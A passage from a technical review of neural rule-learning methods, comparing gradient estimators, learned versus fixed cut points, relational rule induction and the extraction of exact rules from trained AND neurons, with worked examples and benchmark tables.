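| Random binarisation, this weight rounded | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
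| Random binarisation, the other weight rounded | 0.4 | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| Straight-through | 0 | 1 | −2.00 |
| Gradient grafting | 0 | 1 | −1.40 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.5, one draw | 0.77 | 0.20 | −0.50 |

The penalty in the second row is the 0-to-1 version of the penalty for weights of 6. It pulls the weight down by 0.2, opposite to the direction that would fit the example. In the next two rows, a sigmoid turns each weight into a gate. Lowering the temperature first strengthens the gradient and then makes it vanish. For Gumbel-softmax, the two options are to include the condition or leave it out, and the weight is the probability of including it. The draw shown has a noise of 1 on this weight and 0 on the other. Over many draws, the gate is above 0.5 in 40 per cent of cases.

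Straight-through and grafting both start from the full error of the discrete network. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single grafting step raises the weight from 0.4 to 0.54. The rule now contains the condition and rejects the example, so the error is 0 and the weight stays at 0.54. The soft network still outputs 0.27 because the other weight has risen to 0.42. Grafting doesn't make the two networks' outputs match, but this doesn't matter because only the discrete network is deployed.

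Straight-through takes the derivative at the rounded weights, while grafting takes it at the unrounded ones. Rounding can block the gradient to a whole layer. Suppose an OR neuron has a gate weight of 0.4 on a rule. The gradient that reaches the rule through this neuron is multiplied by the gate weight, which is 0.4 in grafting but rounds to 0 in straight-through. With straight-through, the rule receives no gradient through that neuron until the gate weight rises above 0.5.

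Wang and colleagues reject straight-through in RRL for this reason. At rounded weights, every derivative of the plain product is a product of zeros and ones, so it is 0 unless all the factors are 1. The reshaped AND also has derivatives close to zero in most cases, and the exceptions are hardly more useful. RRL adds a tiny constant to keep the logarithm finite. If that constant is $10^{-10}$ and one selected condition is false, the derivative for that condition's gate is about −17 million.

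When Wang and colleagues trained the same RRL network by several methods, straight-through did not converge, and random binarisation and ProxQuant, a penalty method, did not converge well. Grafting was faster and steadier than all three on the three datasets shown. On the smartphone data, the finished RRL scored 98.17 per cent, against 5.05 for the rules from MLLP with random binarisation. That gap also reflects RRL's reshaped AND and its different way of turning measurements into conditions, so it is weak evidence about grafting alone.

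### Five learners with one another's estimators

In November 2026, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez published a fairer test than the usual one, in which inventors test a method on the network they designed it for. They trained five published learners with one another's methods on 42 tabular datasets and left everything else as published. This report has not yet described three of the learners. RL-Net learns an ordered list of rules, in which the first rule that holds determines the prediction, and builds each rule from DR-Net's neurons. GradTree learns a decision tree by gradient descent. NeuRules learns the cut points, the rules and their order together.

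They tried three versions of straight-through. The first replaces the derivative of each discrete operation with the derivative of the learner's own soft version, the second uses a derivative of 1, and the third uses DR-Net's clipped rule. "Soft" means training the soft network and extracting the rules after training. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent, with each learner's original method in bold.

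| Learner | Straight-through, own derivative | Straight-through, derivative 1 | Straight-through, clipped | Grafting | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 31.10 | 31.10 | 31.10 | **66.84** | 58.80 |
| RL-Net | **63.65** | 32.56 | 63.65 | 58.54 | 55.11 |
| DR-Net | **57.98** | 34.80 | 57.98 | 63.21 | 41.26 |
| GradTree | **60.71** | 61.54 | 54.85 | 59.59 | 57.07 |
| NeuRules | 59.55 | 52.62 | 53.02 | 62.90 | **63.96** |

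The worst scores come from learners that had practically stopped learning and mostly predicted a single class. This happened to RRL with every version of straight-through, as expected from Wang and colleagues' analysis. It happened to RL-Net and DR-Net with the version that uses a derivative of 1 without clipping.

No method is best for all five models. Grafting greatly improves RRL's poor score and adds 5.23 points to DR-Net's, but it lowers RL-Net's by 5.11 points, even though RL-Net builds its rules from the same neurons as DR-Net. Results were similar on TabArena, a second benchmark with 38 tasks. DR-Net again improved with grafting, though only from 60.79 to 62.08. GradTree did significantly better on TabArena with a derivative of 1, but its small gain on the first benchmark was not significant.

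The test favored the original methods, because researchers had chosen the learning rates and other settings for them. RL-Net might do better with grafting if someone tuned its settings for grafting. DR-Net's gain from grafting is more convincing because it came with settings chosen for the original method.

For four of the five learners, soft training was significantly worse than the original method, by between 4 and 17 points. The exception, NeuRules, did best when trained soft, although its lead over grafting was significant only on TabArena, where it scored 63.70 against 60.31. But NeuRules' smooth operations become steadily crisper during training, so the soft network should already be close to the discrete one when the rules are extracted. Its result is therefore better evidence for gradual sharpening than for rounding a soft network after training. None of the runs tested the neural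 DNF's procedure of pruning and trying many thresholds.

### The same test inside one learner

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also varied the method inside their own learner, FLARE, where a rule has to select one variable and one label (such as "low") for each condition. In the forward pass, FLARE uses only the selected candidate. In the backward pass, its version of grafting uses

$$
\tilde h = (1-k)\,\rho_{*}h_{*} + \frac{k}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\rho_q h_q,
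$$

where $h_q$ is the truth degree of candidate $q$, $\rho_q$ is its softmax share, $Q$ is the number of candidates, and the star marks the selected one. The number $k$ starts at 1 and falls almost to 0, with two temporary rises on the way. As it falls, the truth degrees of the candidates that the rule is not using have less and less influence on the gradient.

The next table shows the change in macro-F1, in points, compared with grafting. The small model has 100 rules of one condition each, and the larger one adds 20 rules of up to two conditions each.

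| Method | 42 datasets, small model | 42 datasets, larger model | TabArena, small model | TabArena, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through ($k$ stays at 1) | −0.58 | −0.01 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Straight-through, derivative 1 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.26 | +0.21 |
| Straight-through, clipped | −3.82 | −4.17 | −1.65 | −1.88 |
| Gumbel-softmax | +0.69 | +0.57 | +0.71 | +0.51 |
| No gradient for the choices | −2.36 | −2.60 | −2.25 | −2.43 |
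| Soft training | −8.43 | −7.80 | −6.22 | −5.93 |

The differences in the first two rows are not significant. In FLARE, grafting and plain straight-through differ only in whether $k$ falls. Neither takes its derivatives at gates rounded to 0, so this does not contradict the result for RRL, where straight-through failed completely.

Clipping harmed training because it gives no gradient to candidates whose weight is far below the selected one's, so a rule that starts with a poor condition has little chance of reaching a better one. On the 42 datasets, clipped training did even worse than keeping the random initial conditions and training only the points each rule contributes.

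Soft training was worse still, and the comparison with random conditions helps explain why. A FLARE model with random conditions learns its points for the exact rules it will use. Soft training learns them for mixtures of many candidates, then replaces each mixture with a single candidate without changing the points. The loss of about 8 points in performance may therefore come as much from the rules' points as from the choice of conditions. Refitting the rules' points after reading off the rules would show how much of the loss they cause, but the soft runs did not include that step.

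Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that the forward pass should run the same discrete rules that the user will deploy. Their data, together with NeuRules, suggest only that the network has to be discrete, or very nearly so, when training finishes. Training a network that is still soft at the end, and then rounding it once, worked badly for FLARE and for four of the five other learners. But the most accurate method in FLARE, Gumbel-softmax, also uses mixtures in the forward pass. Its temperature falls from 1 to 0.01, so the mixtures are almost pure choices by the end. Whether the network has to be discrete at every step before that is still open.

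### What the noise does

The gain from Gumbel-softmax is small but consistent. To find its cause, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez recorded every rule after every epoch on nine small datasets, using a version of FLARE with only 40 rules. During training, each rule went through an average of 4.6 different conditions with grafting and 7.3 with Gumbel-softmax, which had the higher count on all nine datasets. Rules trained by grafting settled early on one of their first conditions and ended up true to a lower degree on the training examples.

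Either the noise or the falling temperature could have caused this, so the researchers removed the noise and kept the rest. The rules were still as true as before, but the search covered hardly any more conditions than with grafting, and macro-F1 did not improve. So the noise, rather than the falling temperature, seems to widen the search. A falling $k$ is unlikely to be the main obstacle for grafting, because straight-through keeps $k$ at 1 and scored no better.

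For the 40-rule version of FLARE, the wider search with Gumbel-softmax raised macro-F1 on the 42 datasets from 74.00 to 75.09. The full version averages eight models, and Gumbel-softmax did not improve it significantly, although the rules again had more conditions (7.1 per rule, compared with 4.8 with grafting). Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez believe that training eight models already provides the wider search, since a condition never tried in one model is likely to appear in another.

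## Whether the conditions should be fixed beforehand or learned with the rules

A wider search helps only if the right condition is among the candidates. A logical neuron cannot use a haemoglobin measurement until someone turns it into conditions such as "haemoglobin is below 14.9". The user can choose these conditions before training, or gradient descent can adjust them along with the rules.

### Cutting measurements beforehand

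The usual procedure is to place a few cut points on each measurement, often so that every interval contains the same number of examples. Fixing the cut points beforehand lets a doctor supply ones that the profession already uses. All the rules share them, so a reader has to learn them only once. Learning also becomes a purely discrete problem, which most symbolic rule learners need.

Cut points fixed beforehand may be in the wrong places. Five cut points make six intervals, each with a sixth of the examples. If the best cut lies in the middle of an interval, the nearest available one puts one example in twelve on the wrong side. Adding cut points reduces this error but lengthens the list of candidate conditions.

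No set of cut points fits some boundaries well, because a conjunction of conditions on single measurements always describes a box. *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* gives an example with two measurements, in which the class depends on whether one exceeds 0.5 and on which is larger. The boundary for the second test is a sloping line, so the rule learner RIPPER needed nine rectangles to approximate the region.

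In *Neural Rule Lists* (2025), Xu, Walter and Vreeken measured the effect of fixed cut points by giving them to their learner NeuRules, which normally learns its own. The clearest evidence comes from the four datasets in which every feature is numerical. The table gives F1 scores and includes SBRL, a Bayesian learner that always uses fixed cut points, here five per feature.

| Dataset | NeuRules, learned cuts | NeuRules, evenly spaced cuts | NeuRules, cuts from clustering | SBRL, fixed cuts |
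|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Phoneme | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Ring | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Fixed cuts lowered NeuRules' score by 0.11 to 0.14 on average here. However, SBRL did as well as NeuRules on three of the four datasets, so fixed cuts may do little harm to the score of a learner designed for them. Learned cuts had a clear advantage only on Ring.

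The averages over all 20 datasets in this test are less reliable. Xu and colleagues report the loss from clustered cuts as 0.03 in their text but 0.14 in their table. The larger figure includes a fall from 0.93 to 0.33 on a dataset about Android malware. That dataset has no numerical features, so the fall does not show where to cut a measurement. The clustering probably damaged the dataset's true-or-false features.

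### Learning where to cut

*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* makes the cut point $t$ trainable with the soft threshold from the previous section, $p = \tanh((x-t)/T)$. As the temperature $T$ falls from 1 to 0.1, examples far from the cut lose their influence on $t$, while the derivative for an example 0.05 away grows almost eightfold.

Each measurement has several trainable cut points, and the network learns which ones to use in the rules. On a large health survey used to predict diabetes, the extracted rules had an F1 score of 0.861, compared with 0.871 for a decision tree and 0.896 for an ordinary network. There were about 28 rules with two conditions each, while the tree had 31,394 branches. A tree meant to be readable would be kept much smaller, so this comparison exaggerates the rules' advantage in size, but having only 28 short rules is still worth a loss of 0.01.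 On a small dataset of blood tests for breast cancer, five rules scored 0.765 and the tree scored 0.766.

*Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* learns conditions that compare a weighted sum of measurements with a constant, so their boundaries can slope. A sigmoid with a falling temperature makes the weights trainable. "The first measurement is larger than the second" can then be written as a single condition, $x_0 - x_1 > 0$. On the gamma-ray telescope data, the method reached an accuracy of 0.86 with six rules. DR-Net reached 0.84 with 18 rules and RIPPER 0.82 with 27, both using conditions fixed beforehand. On two of the other three datasets, the method was no more accurate than DR-Net but again used fewer rules.

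However, each condition becomes harder to understand, so having fewer rules does not necessarily mean less work for the reader. A doctor can dispute "haemoglobin is below 14.9", but would find it much harder to dispute that 0.4 times haemoglobin plus 1.3 times blood pressure exceeds some number, because the sum has no medical name and adds quantities in different units.

### Learning cuts, rules and order together

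NeuRules produces an ordered list of rules, as RL-Net does, but every rule has its own interval for every measurement. With lower end $a$ and upper end $b$, the truth degree of "$x$ is between $a$ and $b$" is

$$\hat\pi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(a-x)/T} + e^{(x-b)/T}}.$$

Suppose a measurement ranges from 0 to 1 and a condition tests whether it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A value of 0.5 is in the middle of that interval, but the condition's truth degree is only 0.45 at the starting temperature of 0.2. It is 0.79 at the final temperature of 0.05, and the finished rule counts the condition as true.

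The conjunction is a weighted harmonic mean, an average that is close to zero whenever one of its members is. In its plain form, a condition that is completely false makes the rule false and leaves the condition's own weight $w_j$ without a gradient, so training can't remove it. Xu and colleagues therefore add a small slack $\eta$:

$$\hat h = \frac{\sum_j w_j}{\sum_j w_j\,\dfrac{1+\eta}{\hat\pi_j+\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\epsilon}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

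If only condition $l$ is false, this simplifies to $\epsilon/(\epsilon + w_l)$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a weight of 1, the rule's truth degree is 0.001 and its derivative with respect to the weight is only −0.001. The derivative grows in magnitude as the weight shrinks, reaching −0.1 at a weight of 0.1 and −8.3 at a weight of 0.01, so once the weight of a superfluous condition has begun to shrink, it falls quickly toward zero.

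Xu and colleagues call this gradient shaping and write that the weights of false conditions shrink on every update, but they shrink only for examples that the rule should cover. When the rule should reject an example, the loss pushes the rule's truth degree down, and the same derivative makes the weights of false conditions grow. Gradient shaping is useful because it lets the weight of every false condition move in the right direction. Without the slack, the average F1 score fell by about a third of a point on the scale from 0 to 1, far more than with any other change they tested.

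The order of the rules can also be learned. Each rule has a priority, and a softmax with Gumbel noise selects the rule with the largest product of truth degree and priority. As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.1, the selection changes from a mixture of several rules to a single rule. Keeping the priorities fixed during training lowered the F1 score by 0.05 on average. Xu and colleagues suspect that order matters most on large datasets, but the biggest drops in their table are on Ring (0.92 to 0.56) and Phoneme (0.80 to 0.59), which have only 7,400 and 5,404 examples.

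With a limit of ten rules, NeuRules had the best average over 22 datasets with two classes:

| Method | Mean F1 | Mean rank | Median conditions per rule | Mean conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRules | 0.79 | 2.59 | 4 | 7.9 |
| RL-Net | 0.77 | 4.50 | 6 | 9.7 |
| CLASSY | 0.76 | 4.14 | 3 | 2.9 |
| RIPPER | 0.73 | 4.07 | 2 | 1.9 |
| SBRL | 0.73 | 4.06 | 2 | 1.9 |
| DR-Net | 0.56 | 7.00 | 21 | 54.0 |

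On six datasets with more than two classes, its average was 0.83, against 0.75 for RL-Net and 0.74 for CLASSY, a symbolic learner. (The averages that Xu and colleagues print are higher because they leave out the hardest dataset.)

NeuRules' rules are shorter than those of the other neural learners but longer than those of the symbolic ones. They are also less uniform. One rule may use the ages 18 to 30 and another 16 to 24, so the reader cannot apply a single definition of "young" to all of them. In the list for heart disease, one rule applies to women between 45.5 and 66.4 years old. The rule is clear, but a doctor would want to know why it stops at 66.4.

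### Labels that stay graded

FLARE uses one set of labels for each measurement, such as "low", "medium" and "high", and keeps them fuzzy after training. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give each label a trapezoidal truth degree, which is 1 on a plateau and falls in a straight line to 0 on either side. As one label's truth degree falls, its neighbour's rises by the same amount, so the truth degrees of all labels add up to 1.

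Suppose a measurement runs from 0 to 100, "low" is fully true up to 30, and "medium" is fully true from 40 to 60. At 33, the measurement is low to degree 0.7 and medium to degree 0.3. The degrees can be added, so "low or medium" has degree 1. The two labels cross at 35, where each is half true, and this crossing serves as a cut point.

With $L$ labels there are $2L - 1$ plateaus and slopes, and training adjusts their lengths:

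$$\delta = (\text{max} - \text{min})\cdot\text{softmax}(\theta).$$

The softmax keeps every length above zero and makes the lengths add up to the whole range, so training cannot lose a label or leave a gap. At the start, every plateau and slope contains the same share of the training examples. An example on a plateau has no gradient for the position of the label. With three labels, two of the five segments are slopes, so at first only 40 per cent of the examples can move a crossing.

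Graded labels avoid the abrupt changes that crisp rules produce. With a cut at 14.9, patients at 14.8 and 15.0 may get opposite diagnoses, although the difference is smaller than many measurement errors. In FLARE, one rule for predicting income uses the condition "age is young or younger", which has degree 0.92 for a person of 27 and falls gradually for older people. However, applying such a rule requires a calculation. The label names can also mislead, since "low" only means the first label in the partition, and training may move it away from what a doctor calls low.

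It is hard to tell how much accuracy the graded labels add, because FLARE also combines its rules differently from the other learners.

Conditions on categorical variables can also be fixed or learned. FLARE normally gives each category its own label, but one variable in its tests has 15,416 categories, most of them too rare to support a rule. For variables with more than 32 categories, it learns a point in space for each category and uses regions of that space as labels. A condition then reads "$x$ is in {A, F, G}". The reader can see which categories are grouped but has to guess what they have in common.

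### Conditions made by another network

Pixel values are not worth dividing into ranges, because a single pixel means almost nothing. In pix2rule, a convolutional network divides the image into nine patches, a selection step picks out those that contain objects, and another network computes numbered properties of each object and numbered relations between pairs. A neural DNF learns rules from these properties and relations. All the parts train together, using only a true-or-false label for each image.

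Cingillioglu and Russo trained it on pictures of shapes made of five squares and tested it on shapes made of six. The tasks depend on whether shapes match. The "same" task involves two objects, "between" involves three, and the other two tasks involve four. The scores are median accuracies, before and after pruning and rounding, for their version with 14 additional learned concepts. Guessing would score 0.5.

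| Task | 1,000 images: soft | 1,000 images: rules | 5,000 images: soft | 5,000 images: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Between | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Occurs | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| XOccurs | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| All four tasks together | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The soft network is as accurate as PrediNet, a network designed for relations, and often needs fewer images. Its rules are much less dependable. More images improved them on two tasks, but on XOccurs they were no better than guessing, with or without the extra images.

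Even an accurate rule may be unreadable. Cingillioglu and Russo extracted a rule with eight conditions from one successful run on "between", and it was 97 per cent accurate. Its conditions include that object X has property 4, that Y does not have property 6, and that Y stands in relation 6 to Z. A logic program that used the rule on true-or-false versions of the conditions got 91 per cent of 64 test pictures right, so the rule does work as logic. The researchers then tried to find the meaning of relation 6, whose removal damaged the rule most, by comparing pairs of objects for which it was true with pairs for which it was false. They found no connection with shape, colour or position.

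There is no reason to expect learned conditions to match concepts that people have words for. Training favors conditions that help classify the picture, and a condition that mixes shape and position may help as much as one that people can name. Researchers could name the conditions learned from the tic-tac-toe pictures afterwards because each picture contained one of three digits and little else that a condition could detect.

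One solution is to train the first network on named concepts. In one of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's tests, a network first predicts 112 human-labelled attributes of a bird, and FLARE learns rules from those attributes. FLARE was the best of the rule-based methods in five of six such settings. The rules then use named attributes, but people have to label these in the training images, and the first network can still predict them wrongly.

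### Patterns in a sequence

Sequences such as heart recordings are an easier case, because a person can look at the part of the curve that a condition refers to. Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, present a system called NeurRL that learns its conditions this way. It works in four steps:

1. Cut the sequence into short overlapping pieces, and let an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) summarise each piece.
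2. Group similar pieces into clusters. Each cluster is a pattern.
3. Divide the sequence into about ten regions, and compute how strongly each pattern is present in each region. "Pattern 2 occurs in region 1" is now a condition with a truth degree.
4. Learn conjunctions of these conditions.

The clustering uses a softmax over distances instead of a strict assignment, so the classification error can also change the clusters. Each AND neuron's weights add up to 1, and it outputs $\max(2s - 1,\,0)$, where $s$ is the weighted sum of its inputs. With two equally weighted conditions, the output is 1 if both hold and 0 if only one does. With ten, the output is still 0.8 when one fails, so a neuron with many conditions only loosely approximates AND.

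On a heart dataset, one rule predicts the positive class if the curve falls between time points 15 and 25 and rises between 30 and 40. The rule is right for 83 per cent of the sequences it covers, and it covers 89 per cent of all positive sequences. The two patterns had no names to begin with, but they are easy to recognise as a fall and a rise.

Gao and colleagues also compared clusters learned with the rules to clusters fixed beforehand. Learning the clusters with the rules took less time and made the rules more accurate on four of five datasets. The largest gain was on electricity demand in Italy, where accuracy rose from 0.845 to 0.926. On the fifth dataset, accuracy fell from 0.807 to 0.740.

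Over 13 datasets, the soft network's reported mean accuracy was 0.891 and the extracted rules' was 0.842. The best competitor, which builds its rules from typical curve shapes, scored 0.859. The extracted rules' score is probably too high, because the researchers used the test data to decide which rules to keep. They also seem to have reduced datasets with many classes to the task of telling one class from the rest. On a dataset with 25 classes the rules scored 0.932, but always answering "no" would be right 96 per cent of the time, averaged over the possible target classes.

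### Rules about relations

Every condition so far has been a statement about one example, but a rule such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z" has to work for any three people. Payani and Fekri's *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks* learns such rules with an ordinary AND neuron. The candidate conditions are the nine ways of filling the parent relation with the three variables, from "X is a parent of X" to "Z is a parent of Z", and each has a gate weight. In the finished rule, only the gates for "X is a parent of Y" and "Y is a parent of Z" are open.

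To decide whether Ada is a grandparent of Cleo, the network sets X to Ada and Z to Cleo, applies the same neuron with every person in turn as Y, and joins the results by OR. Suppose Ada is a parent of Ben and Dan, and Ben is a parent of Cleo:

| Y | parent(Ada, Y) | parent(Y, Cleo) | AND neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The OR of the last column is 1, so Ada is a grandparent of Cleo. The network needs nine weights however large the family is, and it can apply the rule to people who were not in the training data. Training adjusts the weights by backpropagation through the OR and all the copies of the neuron.

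The copies can inflate the result while the gates are only partly open. Suppose the two gates are at 0.9 and 0.8. For the false statement "Ada is a grandparent of Dan", the four values of Y give 0.1, 0.2, 0.02 and 0.2, and the product OR combines them into 0.44. Twenty more people who are unrelated to Ada and Dan would each add another 0.02 to the inputs and raise the result to 0.62, although nothing about Ada or Dan has changed. Pix2rule instead takes the maximum over the assignments, which stays at 0.2. The amount of computation also grows quickly, since $n$ people require $n^3$ applications of the neuron. Payani and Fekri advise leaving some combinations out when there are very many objects.

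Rules can also refer to themselves. To learn "less than" from "comes directly after", the network applies its rules repeatedly and adds the new facts each time. The first step finds pairs of numbers one apart, the second adds pairs two apart, and after four steps the network has every "less than" pair among the numbers 0 to 4.

∂ILP, Evans and Grefenstette's system from 2018, requires more guidance. Besides its limit of two conditions per rule, it allows only two rules per relation, and the user must supply a template that sets how many variables each rule may have. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space* (2022) explains that ∂ILP assigns a weight to each pair of rules. For "less than", the 153 possible rules form about 23,000 pairs, whereas two AND neurons would have 36 gates. The 2022 system uses one weight per condition instead to save memory.

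A template helps if the user knows the form of the answer, because it rules out many wrong programs, but a template based on a wrong guess can exclude the correct program too. For example, when the data record mothers and fathers separately, "grandparent" takes four rules of two conditions, one for each combination. That is more rules than ∂ILP allows, so it first has to invent a relation that means "mother or father", which it can label only with a number, not a name like "parent".

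*ANDRE* (May 2026) learned the four rules without templates. For each candidate condition, a softmax divides the weight among keeping the condition, negating it and leaving it out. The AND is an average that gives most weight to the smallest inputs, so ten conditions with a truth degree of 0.8 give 0.8, whereas multiplying the degrees would give 0.11. Penalties in the loss replace some of the constraints a template would impose. One applies if a variable in the conclusion is missing from the conditions, and another if an extra variable, such as Y, occurs only once and so does not link any conditions.

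ANDRE and DFORL, an earlier learner without templates, solved all ten classical test problems, including "grandparent" and "less than", while ∂ILP and another early system did not. On artificial data with uncertain conditions, ANDRE's average accuracy on three sets of rules was between 0.90 and 0.94, and DFORL's was between 0.70 and 0.85. When the researchers also gave some examples wrong labels, ANDRE recovered 9 of the 14 true rules. Replacing its AND and OR with the product versions lowered its accuracy from 0.92 to 0.76.

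These tests suit ANDRE because the conditions' truth degrees are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the product is a poor substitute for the minimum, whereas every fact in a family tree is either true or false. ANDRE's rules are also easy to read, but its neurons have little to do with that, because the relations already had names such as "mother" and "father" before training began.

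## Whether a neuron computes the rule that is read off it

A rule can misdescribe the neuron it came from even when all its conditions have clear meanings. The usual way to read an AND neuron is to keep the conditions with large weights and drop the rest. This assumes that every condition is either necessary or irrelevant, but an entangled neuron stays active when some conditions fail and not when others do.

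### Five weights, three rules

*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* gives the example of an AND neuron with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 on five statements, $a_1$ to $a_5$, each of which is 1 if true and −1 if false. The bias is calculated from the weights and equals $6 - 18 = -12$. A negative weight negates its statement, so the neuron's conditions are "not $a_1$", "not $a_2$", "not $a_3$", "$a_4$" and "not $a_5$". If all five hold, the input to the tanh is $18 - 12 = 6$. Each failed condition lowers this input by twice the size of its weight.

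| Conditions that fail | Value entering the tanh | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.000 |
| One of "not $a_2$", "not $a_3$" and "$a_4$" | 2 | 0.964 |
| Two of those three | −2 | −0.964 |
| All three of them | −6 | −1.000 |
| "Not $a_1$" or "not $a_5$" | −6 or less | −1.000 |

The neuron is therefore true when $a_1$ and $a_5$ are both false and at least two of "not $a_2$", "not $a_3$" and "$a_4$" hold. This covers four of the 32 possible inputs.

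A single conjunction cannot express this. It could not contain "not $a_2$", because the neuron is true on one input where $a_2$ is true, and it could not contain "not $a_3$" or "$a_4$" for the same reason. That leaves "not $a_1$ and not $a_5$", which is also true when the other three conditions all fail and the neuron is false.

Only two threshold ranges are sensible here. A threshold below 2 keeps all five conditions, and the resulting rule is true on only one of the four inputs that make the neuron true, so it is wrong on three inputs. A threshold between 2 and 6 gives "not $a_1$ and not $a_5$", which is true on all four but also on four others, so it is wrong on as many inputs as a rule that is never true.

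An exact translation takes three rules:

- not $a_1$, not $a_5$, not $a_2$, not $a_3$
- not $a_1$, not $a_5$, not $a_2$, $a_4$
- not $a_1$, not $a_5$, not $a_3$, $a_4$

A reader cannot tell from a weight of 2 alone whether its condition is optional. If the two largest weights shrank from 6 to 3, a single failure among the other conditions would bring the tanh's input to $3 - 4 = -1$, so the neuron would become a plain AND of all five conditions. Perreault and colleagues similarly object that the size of a weight in this design does not directly show how important its condition is.

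### Counting conditions instead of listing them

Researchers had the same problem in the early 1990s with KBANN, a system that turns an expert's rules into ordinary neurons and then trains them. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compared two ways of extracting rules from the trained network.

The older method, called SUBSET, searches for sets of conditions that are enough to make a neuron fire whatever the other inputs are, and writes each set as a conjunction. The number of possible sets doubles with every added link, so in practice the search has to stop early. The output can also obscure a simple pattern. From a neuron with equally strong links to B, C, D and "not E", SUBSET extracted four rules with three conditions each, which together mean "at least three of B, C, D and not E".

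A rule of this form, called an M-of-N rule, is a conjunction if M equals N and a disjunction if M is 1. The form suits neurons well because an M-of-N rule is itself a simple neuron with weights of 0 or 1 and a threshold of M, as *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out. The same paper observes that a single conjunction usually describes a hidden neuron poorly, since many input patterns can activate the neuron.

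Towell and Shavlik's own method looks for M-of-N rules directly:

1. Group each neuron's links by similar weight.
2. Replace every weight by the average of its group.
3. Delete any group that can never change whether the neuron fires, or that no training example needs.
4. Fix the remaining weights and retrain only the biases, with an activation closer to a step function.
5. Write each neuron as a rule with weights and a threshold.
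6. Where possible, replace the weights and the threshold by counts.

Towell and Shavlik work through a neuron with seven links in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*. Three links have weights close to 6.1, four have weights close to 1.1, and the neuron fires when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 10.9. One large link and all four small ones add up to only 10.5, while two large links add up to 12.2. The small links therefore never change whether the neuron fires, and the rule is "at least two of A, C and F", the inputs with large weights. With a fifth small link the rule would be wrong, because one large link and five small ones add up to 11.6.

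The sixth step can produce several rules from one neuron. For example, suppose a neuron fires if 5.1 times the number of true statements among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. This gives three rules: the neuron fires if at least two of the first group are true, if at least one of the first and two of the second are true, or if all of the second are true. If a neuron needs more than five such rules, the method leaves it as a weighted sum.

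Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two problems in DNA analysis. One was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene. On the training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99 per cent of the time and SUBSET's rules 87 per cent. On the other problem, finding the points where cells cut unneeded pieces out of a sequence, the figures were 93 and 86 per cent. The M-of-N rules were also about as accurate as the networks on new examples, whereas SUBSET's rules were significantly worse, even though SUBSET produced more than 300 of them for each problem.

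High overall agreement can hide poor agreement on the network's mistakes. When the network was wrong about a training example, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer in only 10 per cent of cases on the promoter problem and 31 per cent on the other. Towell and Shavlik believe that extraction removes some of the network's overfitting, which is welcome if the rules will replace the network. But the rules often don't reproduce a particular mistake, so they can't be used to find out why the network made it.

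Counting may also be closer to how promoters work. Hydrogen bonds between the DNA and a protein can form at several places, and a promoter can become active if enough of them form. The expert's original rules required every listed letter of the sequence to match, while the extracted rules accept an incomplete match. Counting also makes the rules for some artificial problems much shorter. In the second MONK problem, which classifies imaginary robots, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of six statements about it are true. A DNF formula needs 15 conjunctions of six conditions to express this, but two counts are enough: at least two statements are true, and fewer than three are.

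The method has two weaknesses. Averaging the weights and retraining the biases changes the network, so the rules describe the altered network, not the original. The method was also designed for networks that start from an expert's rules. Towell and Shavlik wrote in the earlier paper that networks with an arbitrary structure violate its assumptions, and most current rule learners start from random weights.

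### Splitting a neuron exactly

The 2025 paper on disentangling leaves the AND neuron as it is and finds the exact set of conjunctions it computes. The tied bias makes this easier. An AND neuron with this bias is true exactly when the weights of its failed conditions add up to less than half its largest weight. The procedure finds every way in which that can happen:

1. Mark a condition as optional if its weight is less than half the largest. All the other conditions go into every rule.
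2. Find the sets of optional conditions whose weights add up to less than half the largest weight. Keep only the maximal sets, those that would exceed this limit with any further condition.
3. For each maximal set, write a conjunction of all the conditions outside it.
4. Connect the new conjunctions to the output neuron in place of the old one, with its old weight.

In the worked example, half the largest weight is 3. Any one of the three conditions with weight 2 can fail, but no two can fail together, so the procedure produces three conjunctions.

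With less regular weights, the rules can have different lengths. Suppose a neuron has weights of 6, 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 1 on conditions A to E. The limit is again 3, and the maximal sets are as follows:

| Set that may fail | Total weight | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2.5 | A, C, D and E |
| C and D | 2.5 | A, B and E |
| C and E | 2.5 | A, B and D |
| D and E | 2 | A, B and C |

This neuron cannot be written as one count, because B matters more than C, D or E. Towell and Shavlik's method would have to average some of these weights or keep the weighted sum.

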